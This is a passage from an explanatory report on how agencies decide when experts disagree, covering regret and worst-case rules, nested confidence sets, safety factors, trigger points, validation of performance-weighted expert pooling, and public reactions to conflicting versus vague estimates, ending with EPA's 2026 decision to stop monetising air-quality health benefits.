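| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 per cent | 1 | 0.02 | 0.98 | 0 |
| 0.1 per cent | 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0 |
| 0.3 per cent | 1 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 1 per cent | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 per cent | 1 | 10 | 0 | 9 |

The largest regret is 0.98 for acting and 9 for not acting, so the agency acts under this rule too. Both rules use the experts' probabilities without combining them. An agency that ignored the probabilities would compare a cost of 1 with a possible loss of 200. Under the worst-case rule, it would then pay for any precaution that cost less than the loss, however unlikely the loss was.

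The result can change with the panel:

| Panel | Worst expected cost of not acting | Largest regret from acting | Largest regret from not acting | Decision under both rules |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All five experts | 10 | 0.98 | 9 | act |
| Without the expert at 5 per cent | 2 | 0.98 | 1 | act |
| Without the experts at 5 and 1 per cent | 0.6 | 0.98 | 0 | do not act |

In the second row, minimax regret favours acting by only 0.02. If the expert who said 1 per cent had said 0.98 per cent, the agency would not have acted under that rule.

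A little algebra shows why. Under the worst-case rule, the agency acts if the highest estimate is above C/L, the cost of the precaution divided by the loss it prevents. When there are estimates on both sides of C/L, the largest regret is C − p_min × L for acting and p_max × L − C for not acting, where p_min and p_max are the lowest and highest estimates. The agency therefore acts if

(p_min + p_max)/2 > C/L.

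Under minimax regret, only the lowest and highest estimates affect the decision. When the lowest is close to zero, the decision depends on whether the highest is more than about 1 per cent, which is twice the threshold in this case.

Lempert and colleagues also describe relative regret, which divides the regret by the best result available. They argue that falling $100 short matters more when the best strategy earns $200 than when it earns $1 million. If the agency divides each regret by the lowest available cost, the largest relative regret is 49 for acting (0.98/0.02) and 9 for not acting (9/1), which reverses the decision. Absolute regret seems better suited to this case, because even 49 times a tiny cost is small. But an agency that chose between the two measures after seeing the estimates could pick the one that gave the answer it wanted.

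### Searching for the conditions under which a policy fails

Robust decision making, the method that Lempert and colleagues developed at RAND, uses regret to test and improve policies. Analysts list the possible policies and the uncertain facts, then use a computer to calculate how each policy would do in hundreds or thousands of combinations of those facts. They pick a policy with low regret in most combinations, then search for the ones in which it fails. If those are plausible, they redesign the policy and search again.

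Lempert and colleagues demonstrated this with a simple model of economic growth and pollution in a rich North and a poor South over the 21st century. One policy held both regions to a pollution target for 2010, whatever the cost. Using a computer, they found that this policy failed badly when cutting pollution in the South cost about ten times its past cost, because meeting the target then wrecked the South's economy. They therefore tried a "safety valve", which relaxed the target if the cost rose above 1 per cent of a region's output. This policy did better, but it failed in some futures where people were very sensitive to pollution and the relaxed target led to epidemics.

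The last step is to calculate how likely the remaining failures would have to be before another policy was better. The safety valve had high regret in 51 of 2,278 sampled futures. Lempert and colleagues found that a decision-maker should keep it unless each of those 51 was nearly ten times as likely as each of the others, which would give the bad futures a total probability of roughly 18 per cent. Adding a sudden advance in technology, as RAND colleagues suggested, lowered that ratio from nearly ten to five. The demonstration shows how the method works, but Lempert and colleagues did not consider it a basis for real policy, since the model was too crude and no real interested parties took part.

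The same search can help the outbreak agency. Suppose it could pay 0.1 units a year for surveillance and take the precautions only when it detects an outbreak. Acting late, it would prevent 90 per cent of the loss. If the yearly chance of an outbreak is p, the expected cost is

0.1 + p × (1 + 20).

This comes to 0.10 if the most optimistic expert is right and 1.15 if the most pessimistic is. The largest regret is now 0.15, compared with 0.98 for taking the precautions every year. Surveillance could fail if it detects outbreaks too late. If the true chance is 5 per cent, surveillance is cheaper than yearly precautions only if it prevents at least about 92 per cent of the loss. If the true chance is 1 per cent, preventing 56 per cent is enough, and if any of the other three experts is right, surveillance is cheaper even if it prevents nothing. The agency can use drills and past records to investigate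 how quickly surveillance would detect an outbreak, but it has much less evidence about how often outbreaks will happen.

When several rules favour the same policy, the parties do not have to agree on a rule. Mengesha and colleagues looked for this kind of overlap in a pilot study of the capabilities governments would need in an AI emergency. They rated capabilities against a range of scenarios, without assigning probabilities to the scenarios, and ranked the capabilities under five rules. Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries came at or near the top under most of the rules. The exception was a rule that counted only capabilities able to stop the crisis outright. That rule ranked containing a deployed AI model first. The agreement may not hold in a fuller study, because the team did the rating itself and rated only 13 of 65 capabilities, each at most twice.

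### Sets of probabilities

The economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler gave the worst-case rule a formal basis in 1989. Bradley, Helgeson and Hill, in *Climate Change Assessments*, explain the reasoning with two coins. One has landed heads in about half of 1,000 tosses, and nobody knows anything about the other. Someone who must name a single probability of heads might say one half for both, and would then have no reason to prefer betting on the first coin. Many people do prefer it, which seems reasonable. A set of probabilities can represent the difference, with a single value for the first coin and a wide range for the second.

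In Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule, the value of an option *f* is its lowest expected utility over all the probabilities *p* in a set *C*:

V(*f*) = min over *p* in *C* of EU_p(*f*).

If *C* contains the five experts' estimates and utility is minus the cost, acting has a value of −1 and not acting has a value of −10. Bradley and colleagues say the rule is arguably too cautious because it uses only the worst expectation. One alternative is a weighted average of the worst and best expectations. In the outbreak example, the agency would still act if it gave the worst expectation a weight of 10 per cent.

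Another approach is to reject an option only if some other option is better under every probability in the set. With all five estimates in the set, the agency could not reject either acting or not acting. *Regret-based budgeted decision rules under severe uncertainty* (Nakharutai, Destercke and Troffaes, 2024) notes that such rules can leave a decision-maker with a long list of options, and uses regret to cut it to a length chosen in advance.

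### More confidence for higher stakes

Bradley and colleagues compare building a nuclear power station near a town with boarding a bus without a ticket. Each has a small, uncertain chance of a bad outcome. If the power station's benefits and harms were all 100,000 times those of the bus ride, the usual rules would give the same answer for both, because multiplying every outcome by the same number doesn't change which option ranks highest. Yet it seems reasonable to be more careful about the power station.

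Hill (2013), in *Confidence and decision*, proposes that the higher the stakes, the more confidence a decision-maker should have in a probability judgement before relying on it. The decision-maker arranges the probabilities in nested sets. The smallest contains only the best estimates, and each larger set adds less plausible ones, so the decision-maker can be more confident that it contains the true probability. The decision-maker chooses a set according to the stakes and applies a rule such as the worst-case rule to it.

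The agency could arrange its five experts around the median, for example:

| Stakes | Estimates in the set (per cent) | Worst expected cost of not acting | Decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low | 0.3 | 0.6 | do not act |
| Medium | 0.1, 0.3, 1 | 2 | act |
| High | 0.01, 0.1, 0.3, 1, 5 | 10 | act |

Suppose a chain of care homes could spend £10,000 to prevent a loss of £2 million, and a government could spend £100 million to prevent a loss of £20 billion. The threshold is 0.5 per cent for both. The care homes might rely on the median estimate and skip the precautions, while the government might use all five estimates and pay for its precautions.

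A choice made for low stakes may not hold over a wider set of estimates. In the medium set, not acting is best under two of the estimates and acting is best under the third. *Incomplete preferences and confidence* (Hill, 2016) treats a preference as indeterminate when confidence in the relevant beliefs does not match the stakes. The decision-maker then needs a further rule to choose, such as the worst-case rule in the table.

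Instead of putting the median at the centre, the agency could rank the experts by their answers to test questions. With the invented scores used earlier for the classical model, the expert at 0.1 per cent would come first and the expert at 5 per cent last. The agency would need only this order, whereas performance weighting also requires it to quantify how much better one expert is than another. Bradley and colleagues doubt that people who struggle to give precise probabilities can give precise weights any more easily.

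Bradley and colleagues developed this approach for reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which often give both a range of probabilities and a level of confidence in it. For example, the IPCC's fifth assessment stated with medium confidence that the chance of more than 6 °C of eventual warming from doubled carbon dioxide was at most 10 per cent. In Bradley and colleagues' illustration, the upper limit rises to 20 per cent for readers who want high confidence. If a costly defence were worthwhile only if the chance was above 15 per cent, a reader who accepted medium confidence would reject it, but one who needed high confidence could not rule it out. They therefore recommend reporting the same quantity at more than one level of confidence.

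This also divides the work sensibly, because experts judge how plausible each probability is and the agency decides how cautious to be given the stakes. In practice, what one group calls "high confidence" another may call "medium", and Bradley and colleagues acknowledge there is no common scale. *The IPCC Uncertainty Framework* goes further, arguing that the IPCC could not apply a related proposal coherently and might mislead readers if it tried. Bradley, Helgeson and Hill (2025) responded in *Navigating confidence–precision trade-offs in assessment* to a published comment that had also advised against adopting that proposal.

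### Safety factors and trigger points

Toxicologists have long used a simpler way to set limits without an agreed probability. They find a dose that caused no observed harm in animals and divide it by safety factors, commonly 10 for differences between species and another 10 for variation among people. Together, these two factors give the margin of 100 used in the pesticide assessment. If rats show no harm at 50 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day, the limit for people is 0.5 milligrams per kilogram a day.

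Experts can disagree about sensitivity and still accept a limit based on a safety factor of 100. Suppose one toxicologist thinks people are three times as sensitive as rats, and that the most vulnerable people are 20 times as sensitive as the average person. Another thinks both figures are eight. Their combined factors are 60 and 64, so the limit protects vulnerable people on either view. A third toxicologist who thinks both figures are 15 gets 225 and would want a stricter limit. The limit protects vulnerable people only if the true combined factor is below 100, and the method does not estimate how likely that is or how much harm to expect if it is not. Some AI developers apply a similar margin of caution by adding safeguards when they cannot rule out that a model has crossed a capability threshold.

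A trigger point is an observation that the parties agree in advance will change the policy. One example is a safety valve, where the trigger is cost. Popper, Lempert and Bankes (2005), in *Shaping the Future*, recommend a safety valve for climate policy, to reduce emissions without letting the cost rise too far. A government could create one by selling unlimited emission permits at a fixed maximum price.

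Triggers can also help settle a disagreement about probabilities. Suppose the five outbreak experts agree that small clusters of cases are 20 times as common as full outbreaks and occur at random. The expert who puts the probability of an outbreak at 5 per cent then expects one cluster a year on average, and the expert who puts it at 0.3 per cent expects one about every 17 years. The chance of two or more clusters in a year is about 26 per cent if the first expert is right and less than 0.2 per cent if the second is right. An agency that had decided not to act could reasonably make two clusters in a year its trigger for paying.

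Evidence that the risk is low takes longer to become convincing. If the expert's estimate of 5 per cent were right, there would be only a 5 per cent chance of going three years without a cluster, so the agency might drop that estimate after three such years. By the same standard, it would need 15 years without a cluster to drop the estimate of 1 per cent, which is also above the threshold.

A trigger is useful only if the warning comes before most of the harm and the agency acts on it. Lempert and colleagues warn that decision-makers sometimes put off a hard choice by pretending to be adaptable. The agency can make this harder by publishing the trigger, the response and the name of whoever must order it.

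### The most extreme expert and the choice of set

Under the worst-case rule, the agency must pay if a single estimate is above 0.5 per cent, even if a hundred other experts disagree. Adding experts can raise the highest estimate but not lower it, so larger panels tend to produce more caution. Lempert and colleagues list related faults that Savage had found in minimax regret: a view's influence doesn't depend on how many people hold it, and participants can manipulate the result by misstating their beliefs.

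The rule does not always favour precaution either. Suppose a sixth expert thinks that the precautions include a vaccine with a 1 per cent chance of causing 2,000 units of harm. The worst expected cost of acting is then 21, compared with 10 for not acting, so the agency does nothing. It considers only the most pessimistic expert's estimate for each option and rejects the option with the higher estimated cost.

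Hill's nested sets reduce this problem because an extreme estimate counts only when the stakes are high enough to include it. Robust decision making addresses it by calculating how likely the extreme expert would have to be to be right for acting to be worthwhile. If the agency splits the remaining weight equally among the other four experts, acting is worthwhile once the expert who estimated 5 per cent has a weight of about 3 per cent. Officials who disagree about whether that weight should be 10 or 40 per cent can then agree to act, since both are above 3 per cent.

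The more serious objection is that choosing the set of estimates already involves a judgement about probability. Leaving out an estimate of 20 per cent because it seems absurd treats its chance of being right as negligible. Including every estimate that the evidence does not strictly rule out makes the range so wide that the worst case is nearly always a disaster. Bradley, in *Catastrophe insurance decision making when the science is uncertain*, argues that most theories of this kind take the size of the set as given, although a decision-maker must choose it to decide reasonably. Robust decision making has the same difficulty. The figure of 51 bad futures out of 2,278 depends on which ranges the analysts sampled and how evenly, and the calculation starts by treating all the sampled futures as equally likely.

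The philosopher John Broome, whom Bradley and colleagues quote, draws the opposite conclusion from the lack of firm probabilities. He advises decision-makers to "Stick with expected value theory" and do their best with the numbers. This advice is hard to fault when the parties can agree on a rough figure. If everyone accepts that the expert at 5 per cent has at least a 3 per cent chance of being right, and that the others deserve roughly equal weight, the agency can compare expected costs, and the comparison will favour acting.

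But the parties may not agree even on that, and the judgements these rules require are easier to make than a full set of probabilities. Hill's approach requires the agency to rank estimates by plausibility and decide how far down the ranking to go. The agency can publish both the ranking and the cutoff, and anyone can check whether including or excluding one expert would change the result. The search for failures can also turn up a better option, as it did with surveillance in the outbreak example, and an agency will still want to consider that option if it goes on to compare expected costs.

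## Whether accuracy on test questions predicts accuracy on the real question

Supporters and critics of performance weighting disagree mainly about whether skill on the test questions carries over to the real question. This is hard to check because the answer to the real question seldom becomes known.

The study of Dutch office rents is an exception. Cooke and Goossens report that the test questions were 16 published rent indices and the real questions were the rents of 15 properties that an investment firm managed. A year later the analysts collected the actual rents. Across all 31 answers, the performance-weighted forecast had a calibration score of 0.82 and the equal-weight forecast 0.005. The difference is encouraging, but each score combines test and real questions. Rents in one country also tend to rise and fall together, so the result is closer to one success than to 15. The equal-weight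 medians were also slightly closer to the true values.

### Scoring the weights on the questions that set them

For most panels, analysts can measure accuracy only on the test questions. In their review of 45 panels, Cooke and Goossens used these questions both to set the weights and to compare the results. Performance weighting beat equal weighting in 44 panels on calibration multiplied by information, and in 42 on information alone. On calibration alone, performance weighting did better in 30 panels, equal weighting did better in 10, and they tied in 5.

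Robert Clemen objected in 2008 that a method should be tested on questions that were not used to build it. An expert who does well by luck is given more weight, and scoring the combination on the same questions counts that luck again. The analyst may also have chosen the cut-off that scores best on those questions. Cooke and Goossens had themselves already noted that forecasting methods always do better on the data used to set them up.

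Clemen's remedy was to remove one test question, set the experts' weights using the others, predict the missing answer, and repeat this for every question. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) reports that he tried this on 14 panels and that performance weighting won in nine. Chance alone would produce nine or more wins about 21 per cent of the time. Lin and Cheng found a significant advantage for performance weighting when they extended the check to 28 panels, but no significant advantage when they later extended it to 40.

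Cooke replied that removing one question at a time is biased against performance weighting. In his example, one expert puts the chance of heads at 80 per cent and another at 20 per cent, and ten tosses give five heads and five tails. The experts have done equally well, so they get equal weight and the combination gives heads 50 per cent. Removing one tail leaves nine tosses that favour the first expert by four to one, so the combination gives the missing tail only 32 per cent. Removing a head does the reverse, so the combination does badly on every toss it has to predict.

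The coin example shows that Clemen's test is biased against performance weighting. If the coin is fair, a new toss after five heads and four tails is as likely to help the combination as to hurt it, whereas a toss removed from a balanced set always hurts it. But the example uses simpler weights than the classical model does, and does not show that performance weighting would have won the test without the bias.

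Some of the conflicting results also come from faulty programs. In *Supplementary Online Material for Cross Validation of Classical Model*, Cooke (2016) found that Lin and Cheng's scores did not match the published ones even on the full sets of questions. For a space debris panel, they gave performance weighting a combined score of 0.000006, while the published score was 0.25. For a Vesuvius panel, a program by Flandoli and colleagues put performance weighting slightly ahead on held-back questions, by 0.377 to 0.365. The program that Cooke trusts put it well behind, by 0.231 to 0.380. He trusts it because it agrees with his own software, which shows that it applies his method correctly but not that the method works.

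### Holding back a fifth of the questions

Later tests held back more questions at a time. Eggstaff and colleagues tried every way of splitting each panel's questions between setting the weights and testing them. Colson and Cooke applied a corrected version of Eggstaff's program to 33 studies from 2006 to March 2015, which had 4 to 21 experts and 7 to 17 test questions each. Their main measure holds back a fifth of the questions. With ten questions, the analyst uses eight to set the weights, scores the combination on the other two, and averages the results over all 45 possible pairs. *Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2019) added 16 newer studies.

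| Test | Panels | Questions held back | Wins for performance weighting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clemen, 2008 | 14 | one at a time | 9 of 14 |
| Cooke, 2008 | 13 | half, then the other half | 20 of 26 |
| Eggstaff and colleagues, 2014 | 62 | every possible division | 45 of 62 |
| Colson and Cooke | 33 | a fifth | 26 of 33 |
| Cooke and colleagues | 49, including those 33 | a fifth | 42 of 49 |

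If performance weighting and equal weighting were equally good, performance weighting would win on 26 or more of the 33 panels about one time in a thousand. But its advantage was much smaller on held-back questions. When Colson and Cooke scored the panels on those, its combined score was typically 1.4 times that of equal weighting, compared with 3.4 times on the questions that set the weights.

The share of questions held back also matters. Colson and Cooke held back a fifth because the weights are then fairly steady and close to those the full study would use. This is a good reason, but no other share they tried gave performance weighting more wins. It won in 22 panels when they held back half the questions, in 19 when they held back four-fifths, and in 23 on average across all the shares.

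Results varied widely between panels. On held-back questions, the ratio of the performance-weighted score to the equal-weighted score ranged from 0.44 for a panel on surgical procedures to 7.5 for one on errors by flight crews. Performance weighting had scored better for the surgical panel when the same questions were used to set the weights and test them. Colson and Cooke suggest that analysts run the hold-out test on their own panel and consider equal weighting if performance weighting fails it. The size of the panel and the number of questions did not predict whether performance weighting succeeded. Having at least one well-calibrated expert on the panel helped most.

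Cooke developed the classical model and is an author of three of the five tests in the table. Thomas Mazzuchi worked on both the Eggstaff test and the 2019 test. Only Clemen's test is independent of this group, and it is the least favourable, though it is small and uses the biased design. The group has published its data, so outsiders can repeat the work.

Cooke and colleagues also tested whether experts differ in skill. For each panel, they shuffled the answers to every question among the experts, so that each imaginary expert had a random mixture of the panel's answers. If experts differed only by luck, two or three of the 49 real panels would have had a higher average calibration score than 95 per cent of their shuffled versions, but 20 did. Real panels contain a few people who do well on question after question, and shuffling breaks up their answers.

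Cooke and colleagues conclude that this refutes equal weighting, which they think assumes that experts do not differ. But an agency can accept that some experts are better and still weight them equally, because it doubts that ten questions are enough to identify them.

### Are the central estimates closer to the truth?

Performance weighting could improve a panel's answer by moving the central estimate closer to the truth, or by narrowing the range without understating the uncertainty. The evidence for these two benefits differs.

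For central estimates, Cooke and colleagues compared four methods on the test questions of the 49 panels. They report that three of the methods were 29, 43 and 58 per cent "closer to the truth" than the fourth, the plain average of the experts' medians. Here, 58 per cent closer means that the plain average's error was 1.58 times the other method's, so that method reduced the error by 37 per cent.

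| Central estimate | Reported improvement on the baseline | Typical error, with the baseline at 100 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average of the experts' medians (baseline) | – | 100 |
| Median of the equal-weight distribution | 29 per cent | 78 |
| Performance-weighted average of medians | 43 per cent | 70 |
| Median of the performance-weighted distribution | 58 per cent | 63 |

The average of the experts' medians is a weak baseline because a high answer can dominate it. Suppose that two experts have medians of 1 and 9, with distributions that are equally wide on a logarithmic scale. The average of their medians is 5, but the median of their averaged distributions is 3. Much of the 58 per cent comes from combining whole distributions in this way, which equal weighting can also do. Compared with the median of the equal-weight distribution, performance weighting reduced the typical error by just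 under a fifth.

Cooke and colleagues do not describe holding out any questions for this comparison, so even that figure may be too favourable. The bias is probably smaller than for calibration, because the weights do not directly reward medians close to the truth. Eggstaff and colleagues did hold questions back, and found that the performance-weighted median was closer to the truth in 74 per cent of 75 million predictions. The number of predictions adds little evidence, because they all reuse the same questions from the same 62 studies. Still, the direction agrees with the 2019 result, and performance weighting seems likely to improve central estimates modestly on average.

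### Are the ranges honest and narrow enough to use?

The evidence that performance weighting narrows the ranges is stronger. In Colson and Cooke's hold-out tests, when at least half the questions were used to set the weights, performance weighting had an information score of about 1.0, compared with about 0.5 for equal weighting. That difference corresponds to ranges roughly 60 per cent as wide.

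Performance weighting was somewhat less well calibrated than equal weighting. In the 49 panels, the average calibration score on held-back questions was 0.54 for equal weighting and 0.43 for performance weighting. Colson and Cooke regard a difference of this size as small, since the scores of experts on the same panel often differ by a factor of thousands. Still, performance weighting came out ahead because its ranges were narrower, not because they were better calibrated. An agency that cares more about avoiding surprises than about narrow ranges might prefer equal weighting.

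Hemming, Hanea and colleagues (2020) found much the same pattern in *Weighting and aggregating expert ecological judgments*. They did not develop the classical model, though Hanea has co-written a guide to it. They randomly assigned 58 people to eight groups and asked them 13 questions about the Great Barrier Reef, such as how much coral bleaching the next survey of a reef would find. The answers came later, from the surveys themselves.

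The median group had a calibration score of 0.36 with equal weighting and with three of the four versions of performance weighting. Its 90 per cent ranges contained the truth about 85 per cent of the time with either method. A typical range covered about 42 per cent of the spread of answers with equal weighting, and performance weighting reduced this by up to about ten percentage points. With the versions that choose the best cut-off, some groups' central estimates were less accurate than those of their middle-ranked member.

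Hemming and colleagues tested the methods on the same 13 questions they used to set the weights, so their comparison is biased towards performance weighting. Even so, they call the improvement modest and say it isn't guaranteed in other cases. They leave the decision-maker to judge whether narrower ranges justify the extra time and money.

None of these results settles the outbreak example, where the decision depends on the mean of the combined distribution, which in turn depends heavily on the upper tail. The tests score medians and the 5, 50 and 95 per cent quantiles, so a method can do well on them and still give too little weight to the one expert who is right about a rare disaster.

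### How much depends on one expert or one question

A method can work well on average and still give an unstable answer for a particular panel. In a 2018 study of ice sheets and sea level, 20 experts answered 16 test questions. Cooke and colleagues calculated the experts' weights from every possible set of 13 questions, which gave 560 versions. Eight experts received some weight in at least one version, and for seven of them that weight ranged from zero to 100%. Cooke and colleagues accept that the hold-out tests therefore support the general method but not the particular weights a study uses.

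The study of office rents shows how such swings happen. One portfolio manager had all the weight. Combining that manager with a third would have scored better, but the cut-off could not include the third manager without also including the second, who was better calibrated. Removing certain test questions pushed the second manager's calibration score below the third's, so the better combination became possible and the forecast jumped. The calibration score of the combined forecast changed little, so an analyst who checked only that score would have missed the jump.

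De Nooy's 2025 thesis measured stability mainly by how much the calibration score changed when experts or questions were dropped. It found that versions of performance weighting that choose the best cut-off were more stable than the version without a cut-off. That is reassuring about their calibration, but the estimate can change even when the score stays stable. Nane, who co-wrote the guide with Hanea, supervised the thesis at Delft, Cooke's former university.

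How a few test questions are handled can matter as much as how the experts are weighted. Two of the reef questions had a true answer of zero, which the classical model's software handles badly. When Hemming and colleagues replaced the zeros with a tiny positive number, the median group's calibration score rose from 0.36 to above 0.53 under equal weighting and most versions of performance weighting.

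### Quantities that no test question resembles

In all the hold-out tests, the held-back questions come from the same set as the ones that determine the weights. A good result therefore shows that skill carries over from one test question to another, but not that it carries over to a real question of a different kind. The test and real questions may be similar, as with rent indices and the rents of particular offices, or much less similar, as with the spread of known viruses and the emergence of an unknown one.

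There is some evidence that test questions do not predict accuracy on the real question when the two cover very different subjects. Cooke and Goossens cite an early study in which experts' performance on almanac questions, which ask for general facts, did not predict their performance in their own field. Expressing uncertainty well therefore does not seem to be a general skill that any set of questions can measure. Hemming and colleagues say it would be useful to know how different a test question can be from the real one before it stops being predictive. They had trouble finding closely related questions even for the Great Barrier Reef, which is extensively monitored, because they needed questions that new data would answer within three to six months.

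Accuracy is also harder to test when the event is rare. Suppose the outbreak agency found ten past situations just like its own and asked each expert for the chance of an outbreak in each. If the true chance was 0.5 per cent, there would probably be no outbreak in any of them. But even if it was 5 per cent, there would be a 60 per cent chance of seeing no outbreaks. The agency would need 59 such situations without an outbreak before that result had less than a 5 per cent chance of occurring if the expert who said 5 per cent was right. With that many close comparisons, it could estimate the rate directly and would hardly need the experts.

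The agency can still use test questions for parts of the problem. It could ask separately how often a new virus infects people, how easily such viruses spread and how quickly hospitals would notice. Past outbreaks provide test questions about spread and detection, so it is reasonable to weight experts by their performance on those parts. But a good score there is weak evidence that an expert can estimate the chance of an unfamiliar kind of virus appearing at all, so the agency has little reason to use those scores to disregard an expert who disagrees about that chance.

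## What decision-makers do with a reported range

When test scores cannot show which expert is right, somebody still has to make a decision. Analysts can give that person one pooled curve, a single range, or a separate bar for each expert. The choice of display can change the decision even when the experts' answers stay the same.

### Curves, intervals and bars

Suppose an agency asks four experts to estimate how many deaths a pollution limit would prevent each year. The table shows four panels the agency might have. The experts consider every number in the ranges they give equally likely, and the analyst pools their answers by averaging the probabilities.

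| Panel | What the experts think | Pooled curve | Pooled 90 per cent interval | Bars showing each expert's 90 per cent interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two camps | two say 0–20, two say 80–100 | two equal humps | 2–98 | two at 1–19, two at 81–99 |
| An outlier | three say 0–20, one says 80–100 | a large hump and a small one | 1–96 | three at 1–19, one at 81–99 |
| Shared ignorance | all say 0–100 | flat | 5–95 | four at 5–95 |
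| Two theories | all think 0–20 and 80–100 equally likely | two equal humps | 2–98 | four at 2–98 |

The pooled interval is nearly the same in every row, so an official who sees only the interval cannot tell the panels apart. The pooled curve is identical for two confident camps and for four experts who are each torn between two theories. The bars differ between those two panels, but they look almost the same for the torn experts as for experts who have no idea. An official needs both the curve and the bars to tell all four panels apart.

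These differences affect the decision. Suppose the limit costs as much each year as the agency would pay to prevent 40 deaths. The limit is worth its cost if the mean is 50 deaths, as on three of the panels, but not if it is 30, as on the panel with an outlier. An official who saw only "1 to 96" might well assume a figure near the middle and adopt the limit in all four cases.

The kind of research worth doing also differs between the panels. If the experts are split into two camps, a study that showed which camp was right would be worth as much as preventing 15 deaths a year, because there is an even chance that it would stop the agency from paying for 40 prevented deaths and getting about 10. If all the experts are equally ignorant, even learning the exact number of deaths prevented would be worth only as much as preventing 8 a year.

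None of these displays shows whether the experts rely on the same evidence, as the twelve experts on fine particles largely did. Officials can find that out only from the reasons the experts give.

### Conflicting experts and vague experts

People also react differently to experts who disagree than to experts who agree on a vague range. In three studies reported in *Conflict aversion* (Smithson, 1999), people generally preferred two vague but agreeing messages to two equally informative but conflicting ones, and found the conflicting sources less credible. Smithson suggests that conflict makes people suspicious of the sources and forces them to disagree with at least one. But when the outcome was bad, people were almost evenly split between conflict and vagueness, and when a bad outcome was likely, they tended to prefer conflict. Regulators deal mainly with bad outcomes, so they may not share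 the general dislike of conflict.

Two surveys of insurers give some evidence about professionals. *Ambiguity Aversion in the Field of Insurance* (Cabantous, 2007) found that 78 French actuaries charged more when the probability of a loss was uncertain, and more still when the uncertainty came from conflicting estimates. *Is Imprecise Knowledge Better than Conflicting Expertise?* (Cabantous, Hilton and colleagues, 2011) reported less consistent results from American insurers, who priced cover for a home that might suffer $100,000 of damage. In one version, two risk-modelling firms agreed that the chance of damage was 1 per cent. In another, both gave a range of 0.5 to 2 per cent. In the third, one firm said 0.5 per cent and the other 2 per cent.

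The insurers charged 25 to 30 per cent more on average for a one-year contract when the chance was uncertain. They may have done so without disliking uncertainty, since an insurer who averaged 0.5 and 2 per cent would get 1.25 per cent and charge $1,250 instead of $1,000. Averaging cannot explain why prices differed between conflicting estimates and a vague range, but these differences were small and went both ways. Compared with a vague range, conflicting estimates raised the price by 8.5 per cent for floods and 13.9 per cent for hurricanes, and lowered it by 8.3 per cent for house fires.

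Baillon, Cabantous and Wakker (2012), in *Aggregating Imprecise or Conflicting Beliefs*, found that people can even take a small risk less seriously when experts conflict. They asked 61 engineering students in Paris to imagine a risk of losing €1,000, and worked out what certain loss the students would find equally bad:

| What the two experts say about the chance of loss | Equally bad certain loss |
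| --- | --- |
| Both say 10 per cent | €146 |
| Both say between 0 and 20 per cent | €221 |
| One says 0, the other says 20 per cent | €102 |

On average, the students treated the vague range like a known chance of 19 per cent and the conflict like a known chance of 6 per cent. If officials reacted the same way and used a decision threshold of 10 per cent, they would take precautions only when the experts were vague.

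Baillon and colleagues think that the expert who says there is no risk gets extra weight for sounding certain. They warn that experts could exploit this by claiming more certainty than they have. A second experiment, with 61 students in Rotterdam, supported only part of the result. A vague range again made a small risk seem larger, but the students treated conflicting estimates much like their average. The choices in both experiments were hypothetical.

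Newer experiments have again found that people dislike conflicting estimates. Zhu, Shou and colleagues (2025), in *Conflictive Uncertainty*, asked 100 British and American adults to consider a medicine, a gamble, a share and a pair of headphones, each with information from two bloggers. Some participants saw both bloggers give a 30 to 70 per cent chance of a good result. The others saw one blogger say 30 per cent and the other say 70. Participants rated the agreeing bloggers' credibility at 41 out of 100 and the conflicting bloggers' at 24. They valued the options as if the chance of a good result were known to be 45 per cent when the bloggers agreed and 38 per cent when they conflicted.

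The gap was smaller in a second experiment, in which 195 people considered only the medicine. They treated the vague range like a known 41 per cent chance and the conflicting estimates like a known 36 per cent chance. Participants found doctors more credible than politicians, but conflict reduced the credibility of both. However, 36 per cent of participants did not rate the conflicting sources as less credible. In a third experiment, conflict did less harm when the researchers offset the loss of credibility. Smithson co-wrote the paper, so this is not an independent replication of his work.

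*Divergent attitudes toward ambiguous and conflicting information* describes a study of lotteries in which the aversion appeared only when people chose directly between a conflicting option and a vague one. When they compared either option with a guaranteed amount, they treated the two alike. This fits poorly with the first experiment by Zhu and colleagues, which found a clear difference even though each person saw only one kind of information.

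These studies tested students, insurers and members of the public, and their results conflict for unlikely losses, which matter most for safety thresholds. They therefore do not show that officials would consistently prefer either a range or separate bars. They do suggest that an agency that presents conflicting expert views should explain why competent people disagree. Otherwise, some readers may stop trusting any of the experts, or follow whoever sounds most certain.

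### The cost of sounding certain

An agency may worry that admitting uncertainty will make people trust it less. Zhu and colleagues cite earlier research in which people found vague information less credible than a single, coherent message. But a confident message can lose more trust later. In *Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic*, Batteux, Bilovich and colleagues (2022) randomly gave 328 British adults either a certain or an uncertain government announcement about how well COVID-19 vaccines worked, then had them all read conflicting information.

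Trust in the government and intention to be vaccinated fell more among people who had read the announcement that expressed certainty. The difference in intention was fairly small, about a third of a standard deviation. The experiment supports admitting uncertainty when contrary evidence is likely to emerge, as it often is when experts already disagree. It did not compare a numerical range with a single figure, or either one with giving no number.

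### EPA stops putting a money value on cleaner air

In January 2026, EPA stopped putting money values on the health benefits of reducing fine particles and ozone, a gas linked to asthma and lung disease. Harvard's Environmental & Energy Law Program's *EPA Ceased Monetization of Public Health Benefits in Air Regulations* (2026) dates the change to 12 January, when EPA released the analysis for a new rule on combustion turbines, which generate power for industrial users such as data centres. EPA had estimated that the stricter rule it proposed in 2024 would bring health benefits worth up to $670 million, according to E&E News' *EPA drops consideration of life-saving impacts from air pollution rule*. The analysis of the final rule estimated the costs to industry but put no money value on the health benefits.

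EPA argued that the single figures it had published earlier gave the public "a false sense of precision" by making people think it understood the effects better than it did. It also doubted that it should count benefits where the air already met national limits, and objected to counting cuts in fine particles as a benefit of rules aimed at other pollutants. It said it would keep estimating emissions and would resume estimating money values once it had enough confidence in its models. A spokesperson told Axios (*The fallout from EPA's pollution shift*) that leaving out the money values did not mean ignoring human health.

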